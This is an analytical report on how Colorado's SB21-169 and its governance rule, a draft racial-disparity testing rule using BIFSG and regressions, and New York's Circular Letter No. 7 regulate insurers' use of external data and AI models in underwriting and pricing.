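# Colorado's SB21-169 and New York's Circular Letter No. 7: insurance rules as precedents for AI law

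## What Colorado's law prohibits and what insurers must document

Insurance pools the losses of many people, and insurers set what each person pays into the pool according to that person's risk. A life insurer charges a smoker more than a nonsmoker of the same age because smokers die younger, and a car insurer charges more to a driver with two recent crashes. Underwriting is the decision whether to insure an applicant and on what terms, and pricing sets the premium. Insurers have long based both on traditional underwriting factors, such as medical history and the applicant's answers on a form.

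The states are the main regulators of insurers in the United States. State insurance law generally forbids "unfair discrimination", a phrase with a narrower meaning there than in ordinary speech. The traditional rule bars insurers only from treating people of equal risk differently, so two 40-year-olds with the same life expectancy should get the same rate for the same policy. Charging riskier people more is fair under that rule, even if most of them belong to one group.

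External consumer data complicates this arrangement. The legal texts call it ECDIS, for "external consumer data and information sources", and it covers information such as credit scores, purchasing habits or home ownership that an insurer uses to supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors. A credit score does not include race but correlates with it, and a variable that stands in for a protected trait through such a correlation is a proxy. A model with enough proxies can sort people by race without any data on race. Insurers do not want to collect that data either. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reports that they worry asking about race would scare customers away and weaken the defense that a company cannot discriminate by race if it does not know its customers' race.

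### The 2021 act

Senator Janet Buckner sponsored Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169 with the backing of the state's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway. The Senate voted 21–14 for the bill in May 2021, and the House voted 41–23 for it in June (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). The governor signed it on July 6, and it took effect on September 7. NAIFA-Colorado, an association of insurance agents and advisers, had campaigned against the bill, warning in *Take Action Now* (2021) that it would stifle innovation and restrict access to financial protection. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) welcomed it as a way to make insurers prove that their pricing does not unfairly discriminate against good drivers.

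The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169*, as enacted, protects classes defined by race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression. It covers six insurance practices: marketing, underwriting, pricing, utilization management (a health insurer's review of whether care is necessary), reimbursement methodologies and claims management. It exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial insurance, but it does apply to business owners' and general liability policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less.

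Within that scope, the act contains two bans. The first forbids unfair discrimination on any of the listed grounds and does not depend on the commissioner's rules. The second covers discriminatory uses of external consumer data, and of the algorithms and predictive models that use it, and opens with the words "pursuant to rules adopted by the commissioner". The most natural reading is that the second ban takes effect only as the commissioner writes rules, one type of insurance and one practice at a time, after public meetings with insurers and consumer representatives. A consumer advocate could reply that the act's definition of unfair discrimination, which mentions external data, applies to the first ban as well, but that would make the second ban redundant.

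The act also limits what those rules may require. They must let an insurer show "to the extent practicable" that it has tested for unfair discrimination, and the commissioner must consider their effect on insurers' solvency. No insurer has to collect an applicant's race or any other protected trait. Life, annuity, long-term care and disability insurers may keep using medical, family-history, occupational and behavioral information without testing it if it has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to mortality or illness. This exemption ends if the insurer uses the information in a model that also uses external data and tests that model. For example, the testing provisions cover a blood pressure reading if the insurer tests a model that combines it with a credit score.

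The rules must give an insurer whose model turns out to discriminate "a reasonable period" to remedy the problem, but the act does not specify how long that is. The rules must also let insurers use data and models that the Division has already assessed and cleared.

The act keeps insurers' filings confidential. It treats them as trade secrets, exempts them from open-records requests and subpoenas, and bars private plaintiffs from using them as evidence in civil suits. The commissioner may use them in official proceedings and may publish aggregated or de-identified data. An earlier committee version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* would instead have put filings under the state's open records act. O'Shaughnessy points out that confidentiality leaves individuals and civil society groups dependent on the regulator to notice a harmful use of data.

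### When an outcome counts as unfair

The act keeps the traditional meaning of unfair discrimination and adds a second one for external data. An insurer's use of such data, or of a model built on it, unfairly discriminates if three things are true together:

- the data or model has a correlation to a protected class;
- its use produces a "disproportionately negative outcome" for that class;
- that outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and underwriting costs.

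The test applies whether or not the insurer intended to discriminate, and it does not forbid any particular kind of data. An insurer may use credit scores, even if they correlate with race, as long as the third condition is not met. Whether a practice is prohibited therefore depends mostly on that condition.

A hypothetical car insurer uses a credit-based score to sort drivers into two bands. Two racial groups, A and B, buy the same number of policies, and within each band, drivers from both groups file equally costly claims.

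| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Annual premium | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Expected claims | $700 | $875 |
| Share of group A | 60% | 40% |
| Share of group B | 80% | 20% |

The score correlates with race, since group A drivers land in the low band twice as often. Group A pays $1,200 on average and group B pays $1,100, which is arguably a disproportionately negative outcome. Some of that gap reflects risk, because group A's expected claims are higher, at $770 against $735. But low-scoring drivers cost the insurer 25% more than high-scoring drivers and pay 50% more. A surcharge in line with claims would cut the low-band premium to $1,250 and the gap from $100 to $50. The other $50 seems to exceed any reasonable correlation to losses, unless the insurer can point to underwriting costs that explain it.

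Even if low-scoring drivers really do cost 50% more, or $1,050 each, so that the whole $100 gap tracks claims, the insurer may still be breaking the law. The $1,050 is an average over both groups, and low-scoring drivers could cost $900 in group A and $1,350 in group B. Group A would then cost the insurer less than group B ($780 against $830) and still pay $100 more. Whether this is unlawful depends on whether the "reasonable correlation" must hold for all customers together or for each group separately, which the act does not specify.

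The act also sets no minimum strength for a correlation, no threshold at which a negative outcome becomes disproportionate, and no definition of "reasonable". It does not specify whether the outcome to compare is the rate of refusals, the average premium or the premium relative to claims. The third condition is awkward because it compares an outcome, such as a price gap, with a correlation, which is a different kind of quantity. The legislature left these questions to the commissioner, whose 2023 draft testing rule proposed numerical thresholds only for life insurance underwriting. That rule remains a draft.

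The bill that Buckner introduced in March 2021 had a different target. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Bill Would Restrict Insurers’ Use of Consumer Data and Algorithms* (2021) explained that the commissioner could have restricted or banned external data that had "no direct causal relationship" to losses and also unfairly discriminated. That would have seriously threatened credit-based scores, because a low score may predict claims very well but isn't thought to cause collisions.

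The Senate then tried another approach. The May 12 version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) counted a model as unfairly discriminatory if its predictive power came "in substantial part" from its correlation with membership in a protected class, which is close to a definition of a proxy. This test depends on why a variable predicts, whereas the enacted definition depends on how far the resulting harm exceeds the risk, so a model can pass one and fail the other. The invented score in the table would pass the Senate's test because it predicts claims equally well within each racial group, although the insurer overcharges for it. A score that predicted claims only because it tracked race would fail the Senate's test, but it might well pass the enacted one if the price gap were no wider than the gap in claims.

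House amendments introduced the present definition and restored disability, which the Senate had dropped. Kenny Maestas of the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition had told the House committee that the coalition would fully support the bill only if disability was restored. The final law omits a provision in the Senate version for orders of restitution to consumers.

What an insurer's officers must vouch for also changed. Under the introduced bill they would have attested that the company's data and models did not result in proxy discrimination. The enacted attestation is that the insurer has implemented its risk management framework appropriately and continuously, which is a statement about process. "One or more officers" must make it under the session law. (The Colorado General Assembly's web summary still names the chief risk officer, as the Senate version did.)

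### The governance rule

The Division began with life insurance underwriting and held its first public meeting on the law in February 2022. The law firm Carlton Fields (2023) reported that, at a meeting a year later, officials described plans for a governance rule, which Conway regarded as generally applicable, and a separate testing rule for life underwriting.

Life insurers disliked the first draft of the governance rule, which the Division released in February 2023. Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade association, called Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive" (Morelli, 2023, *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*). He thought the draft was too detailed to be workable, expected it to discourage innovation, and doubted that consumers would benefit from the amount of information the Division wanted to collect.

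The final rule, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect for life insurers on November 14, 2023. In August 2025 the Division amended it to add private passenger auto insurers and health benefit plans, starting October 15, 2025. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) found that the 2023 requirements largely remained in place. The biggest change from the February 2023 draft is in scope. The draft, as Morelli described it, covered all the protected classes, while the rule now in force directs insurers to look for unfair discrimination "with respect to race". Reporting requirements are slightly stricter, with reports due every year instead of every two years. The rule kept the draft's requirements for board oversight, cross-departmental committees and written policies.

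The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* applies to insurers in these three lines that use external consumer data or models built on it. It defines such data differently for each line. The definition for car insurers includes telematics, the driving data that a device or phone app collects, while the one for health plans excludes medical records.

The board of directors or one of its committees must oversee the framework, and senior managers must set the strategy and receive regular reports on how models perform and what risks they carry. A governance group below them includes members from departments such as legal, actuarial, data science, underwriting and marketing. In health insurance, a medical provider acting for the insurer must bear final responsibility when external data or a model informs a decision to deny or modify a request to authorize care.

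Each insurer must also keep an up-to-date, version-controlled inventory of its external data sources, algorithms and models, with a detailed description of each item, its purpose and its outputs. It must explain any material change to the inventory. It must monitor its models for drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions change from those reflected in the data a model learned from. It must have written procedures to ensure that the data is credible and relevant to its purpose, and it must review the whole framework every year.

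Many insurers buy scores and models from outside vendors. Under the rule, the insurer is responsible for its vendors' compliance and must document how it selects and oversees them. A vendor may send documents directly to the Division, which is useful if it would rather not show its methods to the insurer.

The rule deals with consumers mainly in its provision on complaints. An insurer must have a process for handling complaints and inquiries about external data and models, and the process must give people the information they need "to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision. The rule does not specify what that information is. An insurer might tell a rejected applicant only that their credit score counted against them, or it might tell them which entry in their credit file to dispute, which would be much more useful.

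Every year the insurer files a report of at most ten pages that summarizes its compliance and gives the title and qualifications of the person responsible for each requirement. An officer signs it and attests to compliance. An insurer that cannot attest must submit a corrective action plan instead. A company that uses no external data attests to that each year and must report before it starts using any. Life insurers' compliance reports have been due every December 1 since 2024. Auto and health insurers filed progress reports in December 2025, and their first compliance reports were due on July 1, 2026. Penalties can include fines, cease-and-desist orders and the loss of a license.

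Because the rule covers only race, it is much narrower than the act. An insurer whose model disadvantages disabled people or women falls under the act's general ban, but the rule does not require the insurer to check for that effect under its framework. Even for race, the duty to act is mostly inactive, because insurers must remedy unfair discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", and the Division has not established any. It has therefore waived the part of the annual report that describes such tests, as ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* notes. The rule also sets no period for remedies, though the act calls for one.

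### Staffing, enforcement and effects on rates

An insurer's explanation of its models is of little use if nobody at the regulator can evaluate it. O'Shaughnessy argued in 2023 that the Division probably lacks the resources to judge from technical details whether a given algorithm unfairly discriminates, because, like most state regulators, it oversees hundreds of insurers on a limited budget.

The legislature provided no new money. The nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected the Division to run the rulemaking and investigate consumer complaints within its existing appropriations (*Final Fiscal Note*, 2021). The Division had the equivalent of 120.7 full-time staff for all its work in January 2026, up from 120.3 a year earlier.

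Colorado has some answers to this worry. The Division has a policy director for big data and AI. The fiscal note also assigned compliance checks to market conduct examinations, the periodic reviews of an insurer's behavior that outside examiners carry out at the insurer's expense, so the Division can use expertise it doesn't have on staff. And checking compliance with a governance rule takes less expertise than a technical audit would, because an official can confirm that an inventory exists without understanding every model in it. But an insurer can keep a complete inventory and still use discriminatory models. Outcome tests would avoid much of the problem, because a regulator can compare results across groups without knowing how a model reached them. O'Shaughnessy's objection remains valid until Colorado adopts such tests.

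There is little evidence of what the law has achieved. The act required the Division to tell legislators each year about any changes in insurance rates that resulted from its prohibitions, a duty that expired on July 1, 2025. The Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies' *SMART Act Hearing* (2025), the presentation for the last annual hearing before that date, described the Division as reviewing life insurers' first filings and working on a testing method, but gave no figure for rates. The same slides reported more than $2.1 billion in premium savings from a separate state reinsurance program, so the department does quantify effects on premiums when it has them.

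A year later, the Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies' *SMART Act Hearing* (2026) presentation reported that life insurers had submitted their second annual reports and that auto and health insurers had made their first filings. Neither presentation mentions an enforcement action, a corrective action plan or a model that an insurer withdrew. Some of this may have happened anyway, since the filings are confidential and the public would not know if an insurer had fixed a model after a question from the Division.

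The law's effect on prices is still unknown. The rule in force requires insurers to supervise and document their models, but it does not directly require them to change premiums. The Division has only begun to receive data that could answer the question. By January 2026, it had obtained detailed pricing and underwriting data from a few auto insurers, which it wanted for designing a test.

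## Colorado's unadopted test for racial disparities

By June 2026, Colorado had not adopted the testing standards that its governance rule refers to. The closest it had come was a September 2023 draft rule for life insurance underwriting, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*.

Under the draft testing rule, life insurers that use external consumer data, or models built on it, would estimate each applicant's race, check whether approvals and premiums differ by race, and search for the variables behind any large gap. They would repeat this every year. The Division had first planned to run the tests itself, using names, addresses and underwriting decisions sent by insurers, according to *Algorithmic Accountability and Proxy Discrimination in Life Insurance*, an article by the reinsurer Gen Re. It left the testing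 to insurers because of concern about transferring that much personal information, and they would report only a summary of the results.

### Estimating race

Since insurers do not record race, the draft would have them estimate it with BIFSG (Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding), which works from a person's name and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, which in words is:

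P(race | surname, first name, area) = P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race), divided by the sum of the same product over all racial groups.

The first term on the right, usually taken from census tables, is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group with that first name, and the third is the share of the group's population that lives in the area.

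Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. A woman with this surname has a first name that is twice as common among Black people as among White people. If her neighborhood contains three times as large a share of the White population as of the Black population, the formula gives a 31% probability that she is Black. If she moves to a neighborhood where that ratio is reversed, the probability rises to 80%.

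Multiplying the terms is valid only if surname, first name and place of residence are independent of one another among people of the same race. Often they are not. For example, relatives who share a surname tend to live near each other.

The draft uses four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and White. It has no category for Native American or multiracial applicants. It also does not specify whether an insurer should assign everyone to their most likely group or use the probabilities directly. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) warned the Division that this choice, or the choice between 2010 and 2020 census data, could change whether a model appears to discriminate.

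### Looking for a gap

The insurer would test approvals with a logistic regression, which models a yes-or-no outcome, and premiums with a linear regression of the premium per $1,000 of cover. Both regressions would compare each minority group with White applicants and could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.

The insurer stops testing if the difference is not statistically significant, meaning that its p-value is 0.05 or higher. (The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.) If the difference is significant, the insurer continues only if it is at least 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums.

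Suppose an insurer approves 80% of its 150 Black applicants and 86% of its 1,000 White applicants, with no control variables and with BIFSG labeling everyone correctly. The standard error of the 6-point gap is about 3.4 points, so z (the gap divided by its standard error) is about 1.7. This is below the 1.96 required for significance, so testing stops. The z for the logistic regression coefficient is 1.9, which also falls short. A second insurer with the same approval rates but ten times as many applicants would have a z of about 5.5 and would have to continue testing.

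A single insurer's result can also change over time, because each year's test adds the latest applications to all those received since it began using external data. Once the smaller insurer had twice as many applicants, its z would be about 2.5 and it would have to continue, even if its underwriting had not changed.

The Academy raised this dependence on sample size in 2023 and asked what small insurers should do if they never have enough applicants in each group. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose a different rule, equivalence testing. An insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance, and fails only if the whole interval lies outside it. Any other result counts as insufficient information. In the example, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 11.7 points for the small insurer and from 4.2 to 7.8 for the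 large one. Both intervals include 5 points, so neither insurer would pass or fail. This seems fairer than letting the small insurer off for lack of data, but regulators would need a plan for undecided cases, which could be numerous.

The premium test's regression compares each minority group with White policyholders, but its 5% threshold oddly compares the group's premium with the average for all policies, including the group's own. The larger the group, the wider the gap with White policyholders must be to reach the threshold. If half of an insurer's customers are Hispanic and pay $1.08 per $1,000 of cover, and the other half are White and pay $1.00, the average is $1.04. Hispanic customers pay 8% more than White customers but only about 4% more than the average, so testing stops.

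The actuaries' other objections were mostly about the controls. The five permitted controls do not include health history, so a group with more diabetes would show an approval gap even if the insurer treated equally ill applicants alike. The Academy also considered the policy types too broad. "Permanent" insurance combines fully underwritten whole life policies with products such as final expense insurance, which have different underwriting and expected mortality. If one group buys more final expense insurance, its premiums per $1,000 of coverage may differ for that reason alone. These false alarms would be tolerable if the test's last step, which accounts for medical factors, could reliably identify them.

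### Finding the variable responsible

In the last step, the insurer would run two more regressions on the same outcome. Both would include all the external variables and traditional underwriting factors, but only one would include estimated race. The insurer would then compare each external variable's coefficient in the two regressions. Under the draft, "any difference" would make that variable, and any model that uses it, unfairly discriminatory. The insurer would have to take steps to remedy the problem "immediately", although the 2021 act calls for a reasonable period.

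The reasoning behind this step is that if a credit score is a proxy for race, its coefficient will include some of race's effect when race is left out of the regression. Adding race should remove that effect and change the coefficient.

The Academy pointed out that coefficients almost always change when someone adds a variable. In a linear regression with a single indicator for race, the change equals the coefficient on race multiplied by the strength of the link between race and the score, holding the other variables fixed. The change is zero only if one of those numbers is exactly zero, which hardly ever happens in real data. In a logistic regression, the coefficient can change even when race and the score are unrelated. The draft sets no minimum size for the change and no requirement that it be statistically significant or go in a particular direction.

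Huang and Hooker's results show how much depends on the missing threshold. They analyzed car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers, using a ZIP code's past claims costs as the suspected proxy and a majority-minority population as the protected trait. With the usual standard error formula, which treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same prices, none of the 34 changes in the coefficient was significant. With a corrected formula, all 34 were significant, but only 16 exceeded 10%, the minimum Huang and Hooker chose by judgment. Under the draft's wording, all 34 insurers would have failed.

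A minimum size would fix only part of the problem, because this step probably does not measure what the act prohibits. The third condition in the Colorado General Assembly's definition depends on how the negative outcome compares with losses and underwriting costs, so checking it requires data on losses, which for life insurance means deaths. The draft's regressions include no such data, and their outcomes are the insurer's approvals and premiums.

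This can produce the wrong answer in both directions. Suppose an insurer sets a base rate for each age band and adds $0.50 per $1,000 of cover for anyone with a low credit score. A regression on age band and score reproduces every premium exactly, so adding race leaves the coefficient on the score at $0.50. The draft would clear the score even if most low scorers were Black and lived just as long as everyone else. Another insurer might multiply its rating factors instead of adding them. A linear regression then fits its premiums imperfectly, and if the errors correlate with race, adding race shifts the coefficients and the insurer fails, even if its prices follow mortality closely.

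The comparison makes more sense when the outcome is losses. Huang and Hooker note that the Federal Trade Commission used it in 2007 on models of car insurance claims to test whether credit-based scores were proxies for race. In those models, a change in the coefficient is evidence that the score predicts claims partly because it tracks race. This use of the comparison is close to the Colorado Senate's test of May 2021. It still would not measure the third condition, but it would use data on risk.

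The Division could reply that the traditional underwriting factors in the regressions already account for risk, but insurers buy external data because they think it adds information about mortality that those factors miss. Most of a life insurer's policyholders also won't die for decades, so it has little claims data on a recent model. This may be why the draft relies on the insurer's decisions, even though those decisions don't measure risk.

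### When the estimated race is wrong

All these steps depend on the BIFSG labels. Xin and colleagues used North Carolina's voter file, in which people report their own race, to check how errors in the labels affect a regression. They assigned each of 1.85 million licensed drivers in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters the average car insurance quote for their ZIP code, age group and gender. The quotes were all for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord.

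BIFSG classified 81% of the voters correctly, but it labeled 32% of Black voters as White. It labeled only 7% of White voters as Black, but there are so many White voters that they made up 22% of everyone it labeled Black.

When voters were grouped by reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Xin and colleagues then calculated what the gap would be if mislabeling only mixed the groups. They gave everyone the average premium of their true group and compared the groups by estimated race. Their figures imply that people labeled Black would pay $2.08 more than the true White average, rather than $2.66 more, because many of them are White. People labeled White would pay $0.37 more than that average, because some of them are Black or belong to other minorities. The gap would therefore shrink to $1.71.

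When they used the actual premiums with estimated race, however, the gap grew to $3.42. BIFSG's errors are not random. Because it relies on addresses, it tends to label Black residents of mostly White areas as White, and White residents of mostly Black areas as Black. The people it labels Black are therefore concentrated in mostly Black ZIP codes, where premiums in this dataset are higher, and the estimated racial gap absorbs some of the price difference between places. In North Carolina this effect outweighed the mixing. It persisted with controls:

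| Black–White premium gap per month | Reported race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Age and gender | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Age, gender, and ZIP-level income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

Where location has little to do with the outcome, mixing could be the larger effect and hide a real disparity. If BIFSG mislabeled the larger insurer's 1,500 Black and 10,000 White applicants from the approval example at the North Carolina rates, about 40% of the applicants labeled Black would be White. If the errors were unrelated to approval, the true gap of 6 points would appear as 3.3 points. That gap is still statistically significant but falls below the 5-point threshold, so testing would stop.

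It is hard to tell which effect would be larger in life insurance. Premiums in the North Carolina data vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, which gives location an unusually large role. Life insurers price mainly on age and health, so location may matter less, although external data such as home ownership also varies between neighborhoods. The study is good evidence that applying a fixed threshold to estimated race can produce errors in either direction, but it can't be used to calculate a correction factor for Colorado.

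Xin and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat such tests as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They also describe an alternative to estimating race, in which a trusted third party holds data on people's actual race and runs the comparison without disclosing anyone's race to the insurer. The act would not prevent this, since it says only that insurers need not collect race themselves.

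### The insurers' alternative

In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers presented its own draft of the testing rule. As Xin and colleagues describe it, the draft would give insurers more freedom to choose the controls and the outcome to test, and would let them estimate race with BIFSG or another approved method. In the biggest change, the regression would also control for the output of the insurer's model, so it would measure racial differences among applicants who received the same output.

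Controlling for the model's score could hide most of the discrimination that the 2021 act is meant to prevent. Suppose a model scores applicants from 1 to 100, based partly on credit data, and the insurer rejects everyone below 40. If the credit data pushes many healthy Black applicants below 40, Black applicants are rejected more often, but a Black applicant and a White applicant who both score 35 are both rejected. A regression that controls for the score therefore shows no racial gap, and the model passes however biased the score is.

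Insurers might answer that a gap explained by the score is fair because the score is their best estimate of risk. But they would be assuming that the score is equally accurate for every group, which a test ought to check.

Controlling for the model's output would show whether human underwriters override the model more often for one group than for another. It would be more useful if the outcome were deaths. If Black applicants who score 35 die later than White applicants with the same score, the model overstates the Black applicants' risk. That comparison comes much closer to testing the act's third condition than anything in the 2023 draft. But an insurer that could choose its own outcome would have little reason to choose deaths, even if it had the data.

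In July the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) liked the proposal's flexibility but found parts of it unclear. It asked what "model outcome" meant, since a model's output might already include the control variables. It wanted insurers to look only for variables that contribute "materially" to a disparity, which would have dealt with the 2023 draft's lack of a minimum. It also doubted that Colorado had enough life insurance applications for significant results on each product, because people buy life insurance voluntarily.

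After a public meeting on September 3, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) wrote a second letter agreeing with participants who considered premiums a poor outcome to test, because life insurance premiums depend on many factors outside the models. The Academy noted that the meeting had not specifically addressed sample size and suggested that the insurers revise their proposal.

### Status of the rule

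Insurers were originally scheduled to file their first test results on April 1, 2024, but the Division had not adopted a testing rule by then. The governance rule already required life insurers to describe their testing in the annual reports due that December, and insurers asked the Division what to write.

The Division answered in October 2024 with Bulletin B-10.004, which waived the requirement that insurers describe their tests. A year later it issued *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (Colorado Division of Insurance, 2025), which applied only to life insurers' reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. The Division expected later reports to describe the tests insurers had conducted, which suggests that it still hoped to have a rule in place by the end of 2026.

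The June 10, 2026 version dropped that deadline. According to ResourcePro's summary, the waiver now covers all three lines of insurance under the governance rule and lasts for each line until the Division adopts a testing rule for it.

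## How New York applies existing law to AI in underwriting and pricing

New York has no counterpart to Colorado's 2021 act. Instead, its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on July 11, 2024. The letter explains how existing discrimination law applies to insurers' use of AI. A circular letter is a regulator's published statement of how it interprets existing law and what it expects of the firms it supervises.

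In January 2019, the Department issued a similar letter for life insurance, Circular Letter No. 1, after reports that life insurers were using unconventional data in their underwriting models led it to investigate (Sidley 2019). Its main instruction was that a life insurer should not use external data or models unless it can independently establish that they do not rely on prohibited criteria or discriminate unfairly (Locke Lord 2019). The 2024 letter extends this instruction to other types of insurance and adds a testing procedure.

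### What binds an insurer

A circular letter does not change the law, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) explains, so the binding duties are in earlier statutes and regulations. Article 26 of the state's Insurance Law forbids discrimination on grounds that include race, color, creed, national origin, disability, sex and marital status. Section 2303 bars unfairly discriminatory rates in property and casualty insurance. Existing regulations also require insurers to have a governance framework and an internal audit function, and to keep proper records.

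Ignoring the letter would therefore not by itself break the law. To penalize an insurer that did so, the Department would presumably have to show a breach of one of the underlying rules. But the Department reads existing law as requiring insurers to establish that their models do not discriminate unfairly, so an insurer with no test results would have little evidence to give an examiner. The Department can check models during regular or targeted examinations, or demand a special report. Courts have also given some deference to its interpretations of insurance law.

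That deference may not extend to every part of the letter. A ban on racial discrimination doesn't obviously include a duty to search every year for a less discriminatory model. An insurer could argue in court that the Department had created a new obligation without adopting a regulation.

### Scope and definitions

The letter covers only underwriting and pricing, while Colorado's act also covers marketing and claims management. New York's letter applies to all insurers authorized in the state, to health maintenance organizations and to the State Insurance Fund, but not to Medicaid managed care or two other public health programs. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, it is relevant to roughly 1,960 companies.

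The letter defines an AI system as a "machine-based system designed to perform functions normally associated with human intelligence" that an insurer uses to supplement or replace traditional underwriting or pricing, or to identify "lifestyle indicators". It defines external consumer data as information used for the same purposes, excluding motor vehicle reports, prescription drug data, criminal history searches and MIB Group's information exchange for member insurers.

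New York's Circular Letter No. 7 applies to AI systems whether or not they use external data, so it covers a model that uses only data excluded from the letter's definition of external data. Colorado's governance rule does not cover such a model.

The letter is less clear about what counts as AI. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the Department chose not to define traditional underwriting, on the grounds that such underwriting does not include AI systems or external data. But the letter defines AI systems partly by how they differ from traditional underwriting, so the meaning of each term depends on the other. A 20-year-old regression model for car premiums could arguably count as either.

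### The three-step assessment

Insurers should complete what the letter calls a comprehensive assessment before they put an AI system into use, at regular intervals afterward, and whenever they make a material change. It has three steps:

1. The insurer assesses whether its external data or AI system produces "disproportionate adverse effects" for similarly situated customers or for members of a protected class. It may stop if there is no prima facie showing, meaning no evidence that points to such an effect at first sight.
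2. If there is such evidence, the insurer looks for a "legitimate, lawful and fair explanation or rationale". If it has none, it must modify its use of the data or system and start again.
3. If it has an explanation, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would "reasonably meet" its legitimate business needs. If it finds one, it must switch and return to step 1. Otherwise it may continue, but it must repeat the search at least once a year.

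American courts follow a similar sequence in employment discrimination cases, but the worker has to identify the less discriminatory alternative. New York assigns that task to the insurer, which knows its own models far better than any customer does.

The hypothetical car insurer from the first section charges group A $100 more than group B on average, and it might accept that gap as a prima facie showing. Claims explain only about half of the gap, so at step 2 the insurer would probably have to cut its surcharge for low credit scores until the gap shrank to $50. In Colorado, that would probably satisfy the act's definition, at least if "reasonable correlation" applies to all customers together. In New York, the insurer would also have to look for another variable. If annual mileage predicted claims equally well and produced a gap of only $20, the insurer would have to use mileage instead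 of credit scores.

The letter is harder to apply when the alternative predicts claims slightly less well. An insurer that adopted it would overcharge some low-risk drivers, who could leave for a competitor that still used credit scores. The insurer could argue that the alternative does not reasonably meet its needs, and the letter does not specify how much accuracy an insurer must give up.

Under the letter, insurers should also check for proxies by evaluating how far their external data correlates with membership in a protected class in a way "that may result in unfair discrimination". If they find a correlation, they should consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires the data. Debevoise & Plimpton acknowledge that this could cover any correlated variable, but they prefer to limit it to variables that predict risk largely because they track a protected trait. The broader reading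 seems more natural. A variable that works mainly by tracking race could hardly be a business necessity, so under the narrow reading the answer would almost always be no.

Finally, the insurer must be able to explain how its system works and describe a logical relationship between the variables and a customer's risk. This requirement is weaker than the "direct causal relationship" in Colorado's original bill, and an insurer can probably offer a plausible explanation for most variables that predict claims.

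### Choosing a measure

The letter suggests six kinds of statistical measure. The approval rates from the previous section, 80% for Black applicants and 86% for White applicants, show how differently they can describe the same gap:

| Measure | What it shows | Result for 80% and 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | One group's approval rate divided by the other's | 0.93 |
| Denials odds ratio | One group's odds of refusal divided by the other's | 1.54 |
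| Standardized mean difference | The gap in average outcomes, in standard deviations | 0.16 |
| Z-tests and t-tests | Whether the gap is statistically significant | Depends on the number of applicants |
| Marginal effects | How a small change in a variable alters the chance of refusal | Requires the model |
| Drivers of disparity | Which variables cause the gap | Requires the model |

The odds of refusal are 20 to 80 (0.25) for Black applicants and 14 to 86 (0.163) for White applicants, which gives the ratio of 1.54. From the same data, an insurer could report that the approval rate for Black applicants is 93% of the rate for White applicants, well above the 80% that American employment regulators use as a rule of thumb, while a critic could report that Black applicants' odds of refusal are 54% higher.

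The two measures differ more when an insurer approves almost everyone. If it approves 98% of one group and 99% of another, the adverse impact ratio is 0.99, but the denials odds ratio is 2.02 because the insurer refuses the first group twice as often.

The Department encourages insurers to use several measures but sets no threshold for any of them. An insurer that relied on the adverse impact ratio and set its threshold at 0.8 could stop at step 1 in both examples, without explaining the gap or searching for an alternative. The insurer would have to document its reasoning, and an examiner could challenge that choice, but only after asking for the documents.

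### Inferring protected status

New York insurers can't fill gaps in their data by asking applicants about their race, because a 1964 circular letter cited by Debevoise & Plimpton banned questions about race, color, creed and national origin from insurance forms. Under the 2024 letter, insurers need to test only for classes whose members they can identify from data they already have or by reasonable inference "using accepted statistical methodologies". The Department does not expect them to collect more data. Insurers may infer a protected trait for testing, although their models should not be based on one.

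The Department mentions Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a version of BIFSG without first names, but does not endorse any method (Gaul and Potesky, 2024, *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*). An insurer that uses BISG would face the errors that Xin and colleagues found in BIFSG, which can widen or hide a racial gap.

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton expects testing to cover race and perhaps sex. This may be too narrow, because an insurer that already records marital status or disability can test for discrimination on those grounds too. New York also protects victims of domestic violence and living organ donors, but an insurer can't identify either group from names and addresses. An insurer with no other data on these groups would not have to test for discrimination against them, though it is still prohibited from discriminating against them.

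### Oversight, vendors and notices

The governance provisions resemble Colorado's. They call for board oversight, a committee drawn from several departments and a documented inventory of AI systems, including those in development or recently retired. The insurer's internal auditors should check whether staff follow the procedures.

New York differs from Colorado mainly in reporting. Colorado's insurers file a report every year with an officer's attestation, while New York's keep their documents ready in case the Department requests them. New York's approach is less work for insurers and the Department, but the Department gets no regular overview of which insurers use which models.

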